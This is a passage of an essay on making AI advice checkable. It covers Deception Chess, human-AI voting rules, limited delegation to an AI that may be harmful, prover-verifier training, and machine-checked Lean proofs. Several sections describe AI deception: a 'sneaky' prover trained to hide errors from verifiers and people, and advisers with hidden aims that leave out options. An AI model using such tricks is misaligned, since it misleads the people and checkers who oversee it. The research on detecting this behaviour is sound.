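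Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He said judging a suggested move was much easier than thinking of one, and that the advice made him play better than usual. This supports the hope that people can use advice from experts they do not trust. But his advisers were only moderately better than he was, and he doubted the result would hold with much stronger advisers.

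It did not hold in the second game, where the player was a beginner and the advisers were strong club players. The honest adviser warned that a capture would be a terrible blunder, but the beginner, who was short of time, made it anyway and lost. The advisers could explain only the next move or two in terms he could follow, and beyond that the honest one had little advantage over the liars. The beginner was also confused about chess notation, which may have hurt him as much as the lies did. The organizer never ran more than two games, so they are best read as illustrations. But they show how a liar can build a good record, and how an honest expert can lose an argument to someone who only sounds reasonable.

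### AI advisers for major decisions

Decisions about war, pandemics or AI offer even less chance to learn from results. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, still hopes that AI advisers could help humanity avoid a disaster. The plan requires that people trust their advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and that different people's advisers have enough in common to trust one another's reasoning. If a runaway acceleration of AI progress were dangerous, all the advisers would then say so. Governments and citizens would know that everyone else had heard the same warning, which would make it easier to agree on a response.

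Goldhaber assumes that the advice would be good, and lists the difficulty of checking it among the reasons for skepticism. Other reasons are that advisers might flatter their users' existing beliefs or favor the companies that built the advisers. Agreement among advisers with similar training would not prove that their advice is good.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) looks at what an AI adviser should say. Its author spent a couple of days writing test cases, putting them to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and comparing the replies with an ideal answer. In one case, the head of an AI company says that the safety team cannot rule out that a new model is deceptive, but that rivals are unlikely to pause. The chatbots mostly replied with detailed strategic analysis, but the author wanted them to question how the executive was making the decision.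 The ideal answer suggests consulting the board and outside auditors, asking the rivals directly, and considering a 90-day pause with conditions for ending it.

Advice of this kind partly avoids the problem of checking. An executive may not be able to tell whether "do not pause" is right, but can easily see that nobody has called the rivals. A temporary pause is also easier to reverse than a release. But an adviser with a hidden aim could still choose which options to mention, and the executive would not notice the ones it left out.

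Forethought also wants the AI to raise ethical considerations that the user has overlooked, and to say that it is doing so. Goldhaber warns that people will stop trusting an adviser built to promote a particular policy. Being open reduces the risk of losing trust but does not remove it, because a user who disagrees about what is ethical may still see the reminder as promotion.

People might also ignore good advisers. American officials hardly used a prediction market that gave them accurate probabilities, and cities dropped most of the messages that their own trials had tested. But people seem to follow chatbots' advice about their own lives, so the objection applies mainly to institutions, where acting on advice requires someone else's approval or budget. Competition may weaken the objection even in institutions. Forethought suggests that people who rely more on AI may become more successful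 and gain outsized influence. Decision-makers could then go from ignoring AI advice to following it without learning to judge it.

### Combining judgments without advice

People and AI can also decide together without either advising the other. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI.

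Berger and colleagues simulated the rule with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. The two methods differ in what happens when the AI and the first person disagree, which was about a third of the time:

| Who was right at first | Cases per 100 | Correct when the person gets AI advice | Correct when a second person decides |
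|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| The person | 13 | 10 | 6 |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right, the second person, who had no answer to defend, sided with it about twice as often as they did. The second person also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI made fewer mistakes than the people did.

The rule needs more labor, since a second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also did no better on average than the AI alone. Someone who always sided with the AI would have been right in 21 of the 34 disagreements, the same number as the rule. But under the rule, at least one person independently reaches each decision. An AI with bad aims cannot persuade anyone, because nobody hears from it before deciding.

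Its weakness is that people have to be good at the task. If the three judgments are independent, each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then

accuracy of the rule = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where both people are right, and the second covers cases where only one is right and the AI agrees with that person. If each person and the AI are right 80% of the time, the rule is right about 90% of the time. If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI 95%, the rule is right only 82% of the time, because two mistaken people outvote the AI. In the data, the rule did worse than AI advice with explanations only on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing. So the rule works best on tasks where people have the least need for advice. It also requires a fixed set of answers, so it cannot use a plan that only the AI has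 thought of.

### Letting the AI decide within limits

Fudenberg and Liang remove the human veto. In their model, an AI chooses which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others, and it may be trying either to help or to do as much damage as possible. People limit the information it has about the patients and fix the number it must treat, a number that is easy to verify afterward, but they do not review its choices.

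Suppose the treatment would help 400 of 900 patients by one unit each and harm the other 500 by one unit each. Without AI, it is best to treat nobody. The table compares two ways of delegating:

| What the AI's information may reveal | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who would benefit | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| Who is sure to benefit, but no group where fewer than a third would | 150 | +150 | −50 |

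With full information, a harmful AI can pick 400 patients who would all suffer. With limited information, the worst it can do is fill the 150 places from a group in which a third would benefit, so that 50 gain and 100 lose. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would value delegation at −100 with full information and +25 with limited information, and so would find it worthwhile only when information is limited.

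The limit deliberately restricts some kinds of information more than others. Most patients in this example would not benefit, so an aligned AI helps by finding those who would. Information that identifies the patients most likely to suffer is more useful to a harmful AI than to an aligned one. When most patients would benefit, the reverse is true, and people should restrict information about who is sure to benefit.

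Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups' decisions people should take away from the AI first. Suppose a treatment helps 44% of young patients, 70% of middle-aged ones and 10% of the oldest. As people worry more about the worst case, they should take away decisions about the oldest patients first, then the middle-aged and finally the young. Treating none of the oldest is right for 90% of them, so the AI can add little. It can add more for the young, because even the best simple rule, treating none of them, is wrong for 44%.

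The approach requires people to know how often the treatment works in each group and to guarantee a limit on how much the AI's information can reveal. That guarantee may be hard to give because a capable AI can find patterns in medical records that nobody else has noticed. The limit on numbers also requires many similar cases. A hospital can decide in advance to treat 150 of 900 patients, but a president making a single decision about whether to go to war cannot set such a number.

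## What it costs to make AI advice checkable

A cap on numbers doesn't help with a single large decision, but people can ask the AI to put its advice in a form they can check. Whatever they give up for this is the legibility cost. The lost accuracy is the legibility tax, a term Kirchner and colleagues take from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A less accurate adviser can still be the better choice if people catch enough of its mistakes.

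### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the prover had used about a thousand times as much computing power in its initial training. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem. The training ran in rounds:

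1. The verifier reads equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by earlier provers and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover solves problems in one of two roles, which the researchers assign at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
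3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's reading, reset both models and begin again.

The helpful role trains for completeness, which requires correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky role trains for soundness, because the verifier learns in each round from every trick that worked in the one before. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, its multiplications were all correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got 75 for the father's age, an error that a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss.

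Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to its rule first and that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are more limited, so training can only approximate this outcome.

The method also fails if the details are wrong. A reward that put the correctness of a solution ahead of its persuasiveness worked badly. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without looking for mistakes. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, the solutions degenerated into padding about "useful concepts" and "useful notations". Kirchner and colleagues suspect that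 a checker can be too weak for the task, which is discouraging for people who want advice from an AI far more capable than they are.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

No people took part in this training, so the researchers tested whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per problem to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, were paid the same whatever they answered, and got no feedback. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

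For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

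After checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the starting model. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the checkable prover kept half of the possible improvement, which would mean that the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

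The number of points lost by making solutions easier to check depends on the time limit. Someone with an hour for each problem might have been able to check the untidy solutions and so keep the other 20 points.

The test also provides little evidence about deception, because the wrong solutions were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Only a pilot study with ten people used the sneaky prover's solutions, and its readers spotted fewer of the flaws as the models' training went on. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. If the result is right, the method makes honest solutions easier to judge but also produces a model that is better at fooling people. Developers would have to keep that model away from users, though the researchers suggest it could help train AI critics.

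Finally, the method needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on these would also write more legibly about other problems, but they did not test this and used only one set of school problems.

### A separate translator

In the original method, the prover's text was both its working and its justification. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might exaggerate the tax, since a model could solve a problem in whatever way works best and write up the solution for readers afterward. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver only for correctness and then leaving it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer, learned to write convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one.

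On 1,024 test problems, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, with one model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator lost about one correct answer in a thousand, so the tax nearly vanished. No people read the translations, so whether they helped readers is unknown. Kim and Lee observed only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. Their models were small and old, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. An even smaller verifier brought little improvement.

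The last row probably makes the older method look worse than it is. The method lost 35 points here, compared with 20 in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of the loss.

A translator also passes on the solver's mistakes, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. In those cases, a good translation has to leave the mistake visible. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the original, so a faithful translation may contain an argument the solver never used. That matters only to someone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer, since any valid argument shows that the answer is right.

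### Accurate models that weaker ones cannot follow

Models not trained for legibility still differ in how much their reasoning helps a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took the step-by-step reasoning that 12 openly available models had written on the way to correct answers. They showed two weak models increasing portions of it, starting with the first few percent, and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. The problems came from math competitions, graduate-level science and law school admission tests.

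| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

More accurate models tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best on both measures, so greater accuracy does not have to make a model less helpful. Part of the trade-off may instead be longer reading time, because longer reasoning helped the weak models more (a correlation of 0.68). OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens, or word fragments, per problem, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh for helpfulness, averaged 686.

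Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. When the reasoning came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness, the weak models raised fewer false alarms in math and in the logic puzzles with planted errors. They also caught more errors in math, but not in the puzzles. On the science questions, helpfulness made no difference once the researchers controlled for length. A reader can redo a multiplication from what is on the page, but cannot tell from the page whether a chemical reacts as the author says, and the patient with the painful appendix cannot check medical advice that way either.

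These readers were again models, not people. The results are correlations, so they do not show that making a model's reasoning more helpful would make it easier to check. The study left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

### When the tax is worth paying

Suppose that a recipient who decides alone is right 50% of the time. She follows a share u of the advice at random, because she cannot tell right from wrong, and otherwise relies on her own judgment:

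accuracy = u × adviser's accuracy + (1 − u) × own accuracy

With an uncheckable adviser who is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3u. With a checkable adviser who is right 60% of the time and whom she always follows, it is 0.6. The checkable adviser is better only if u is below 1/3, so she would have to refuse the better adviser more than two times in three. In general,

break-even uptake = (checkable adviser − own accuracy) / (uncheckable adviser − own accuracy)

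A recipient who is right only 30% of the time on her own loses more by refusing, and her break-even point is 60%, compared with 20% for one who is right 55% of the time.

Many people follow more than a third of the advice they receive. In the finance experiment, self-assured participants accepted 38% of the AI's recommendations, and the others accepted nearly twice as much. American cities followed less than a third, but they had already checked the advice in their own trials. A 20-point loss is therefore hard to justify solely as a way to get people to follow advice.

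The case is much better if the recipient uses the check to reject mistakes. Let a be the checkable adviser's accuracy, r the share of right advice she accepts and w the share of wrong advice she accepts. Whenever she rejects advice, she falls back on her own judgment:

accuracy = a × r + [a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × (1 − w)] × own accuracy

For the 60% adviser and a recipient who is right half the time alone, this gives:

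| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Her accuracy | Share of the 80% adviser's advice she would have to follow to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 40% | 69% | 63% |
| 90% | 20% | 73% | 77% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With a perfect check, the adviser who is right 60% of the time is as useful to her as one who is right 80% of the time and whom she always obeys. She accepts the 60 right answers in every 100 and gets half of the other 40 right by herself.

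That last step is optimistic, because the questions the adviser gets wrong are probably hard for her too. If she gets only 20% of those right and 70% of the rest, which keeps her overall accuracy at 50%, a perfect check raises her accuracy to 68% instead of 80%. People can also judge uncheckable advice to some extent. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants accepted 78% of GPT-5's right advice and 63% of its wrong advice. Someone who treated the 80% adviser's advice that way would be right about 75% of the time, a higher accuracy than in every row of the table except the perfect check.

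A less accurate adviser whose advice is easier to check can be the better choice when wrong advice does serious harm. Suppose that following right advice gains one unit, following wrong advice loses L units, and refusing advice changes nothing. Someone who always follows the 80% adviser gains 0.8 − 0.2L units on average. Someone who accepts 90% of the 60% adviser's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice gains 0.54 − 0.08L, which is more whenever L exceeds about 2.2. Giving up this much accuracy is therefore a poor choice for film recommendations but could be a good one for surgery, if surgical advice could be made that easy to check.

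### Chess partners and chess lessons

Good advice may also be useless to someone who cannot carry it out. The strongest move in chess sometimes works only if the player finds a difficult follow-up. Karim Hamade and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 with two kinds of team chess. In one, a strong program and a weak one play on the same side, and one of them is picked at random each turn to make the move. In the other, the strong program names the type of piece to move, and the weak one chooses the move. The weak partners were programs that imitate human players.

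Hamade and colleagues built strong chess programs that took a weak partner's habits into account. These programs were worse at ordinary chess than a leading engine, but their teams did better than teams led by that engine because the programs steered the game toward positions the weak partner could handle. This worked even though the partner never checked anything. People might benefit in the same way from an AI that recommends the best plan they can follow, but the experiments did not test this because the partners were programs.

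People can also narrow the gap by learning what the adviser knows. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal workings for ideas that were missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

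Four players are too few to show how much such lessons help in general, and these four were among the people best prepared to learn from AlphaZero. The beginner in the second game of *Deception Chess* could follow his advisers only a move or two ahead, and would have needed years of study before he could learn from such lessons.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, people can be sure of a result without learning anything from it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading one line per second without a break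 would take more than six months.

The computer checks those lines, so nobody has to read them, and an AI can write its proof in whatever way works best without losing accuracy. But people still have other work to do when an AI has written the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, describes that work.

People who rely on a computer-checked proof first have to find out exactly what statement the computer checked. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in the proof-checking language Lean is wrong, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement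 of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

The code may also prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did. The checking is still worth having. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

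Someone then has to run the check, which can take more computing power than they have. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Putting an existing proof into Lean takes work too, although AI has made it much faster. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe supervising AI agents that wrote 126,367 lines in 63 days to verify a theorem about quantum computation. Specialist teams have needed years for landmark projects of this kind. The work also corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof and strengthened the main theorem.

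Without Lean, people have to read the proofs themselves. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that undergraduates needed about 90 hours to label 864 proofs written in ordinary language as right or wrong, or roughly six minutes each. Software that translates such proofs into Lean can save that time, but it makes mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that, in tests, one such system wrongly found an error in 11 of 56 correct student proofs and called another 4 incomplete, so a student who trusted it would have doubted more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

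### What the experts still had to do

Expert reviews of two results from this autumn show how much people may still have to check after a computer has checked every step. In the first, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

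The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker would not detect.

On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were checking the definitions against the standard ones and hoped to finish very soon, but they did not report the outcome until November 25. They kept the proof private in the meantime, which caused a good deal of controversy. They now release new material at once and mark it as unassessed, so readers may see a result before anyone can tell them what it establishes.

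Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography include a new quantum attack on some lattice methods, which are a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. The proofs are machine-checked, but they leave open a different question, which is whether a bank, for example, should change its software. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, appeared two weeks after Anthropic shared the findings with several of them.

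By the theorem, the attack takes roughly n^(log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured component of the system. For large n, that is far fewer than cryptographers had expected. But the current American standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. For the smallest versions in use, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more computation than previously known attacks need. CIRG therefore recommends continuing the move to these standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives in case someone improves the attack. Ryan (2026) also explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice cryptography.

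A bank's managers cannot check CIRG's estimate, just as they could not have checked the theorem. They no longer have to trust Anthropic's proof, because a computer has checked it, but they still have to trust CIRG to tell them what it means for the bank. CIRG also relied on AI, using models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost.

Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and support its call to move faster to the new standards. Other organizations cannot check this advice while the weaknesses remain secret, but they can see that Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the migration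 of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. This expensive step is more credible than words alone, although it shows only that the companies believe their own advice.

Understanding why a result is true takes further work. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) goes through OpenAI's October papers to identify the central idea in each and judge whether it is new. Mathematicians need these ideas to prove other theorems, but someone who only wants to use a result does not need them.

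The table is organized by what people give up to make advice checkable, but who gives it up also varies. One expert review of a theorem can serve everyone who uses it, whereas a patient who wants to check her surgeon's advice has to pay for a review of her own case.

| Cost | Examples | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% instead of 80% on school math for Kirchner and colleagues; almost nothing with the translator of Kim and Lee, which no people tested | Everyone who uses the adviser |
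| Checking time | Up to 45 seconds for a school problem; about 6 minutes for a written proof in *ProofVerifier* | Each reader, for each piece of advice |
| Expert labor | 63 days of supervised work for Lu and colleagues; about two weeks for the lattice assessment by CIRG | A few specialists, usually once for each result |
| Scope of advice | Training needs questions with known answers; Lean needs a precise mathematical statement; secret evidence stays uncheckable | People whose questions do not fit, including most patients |
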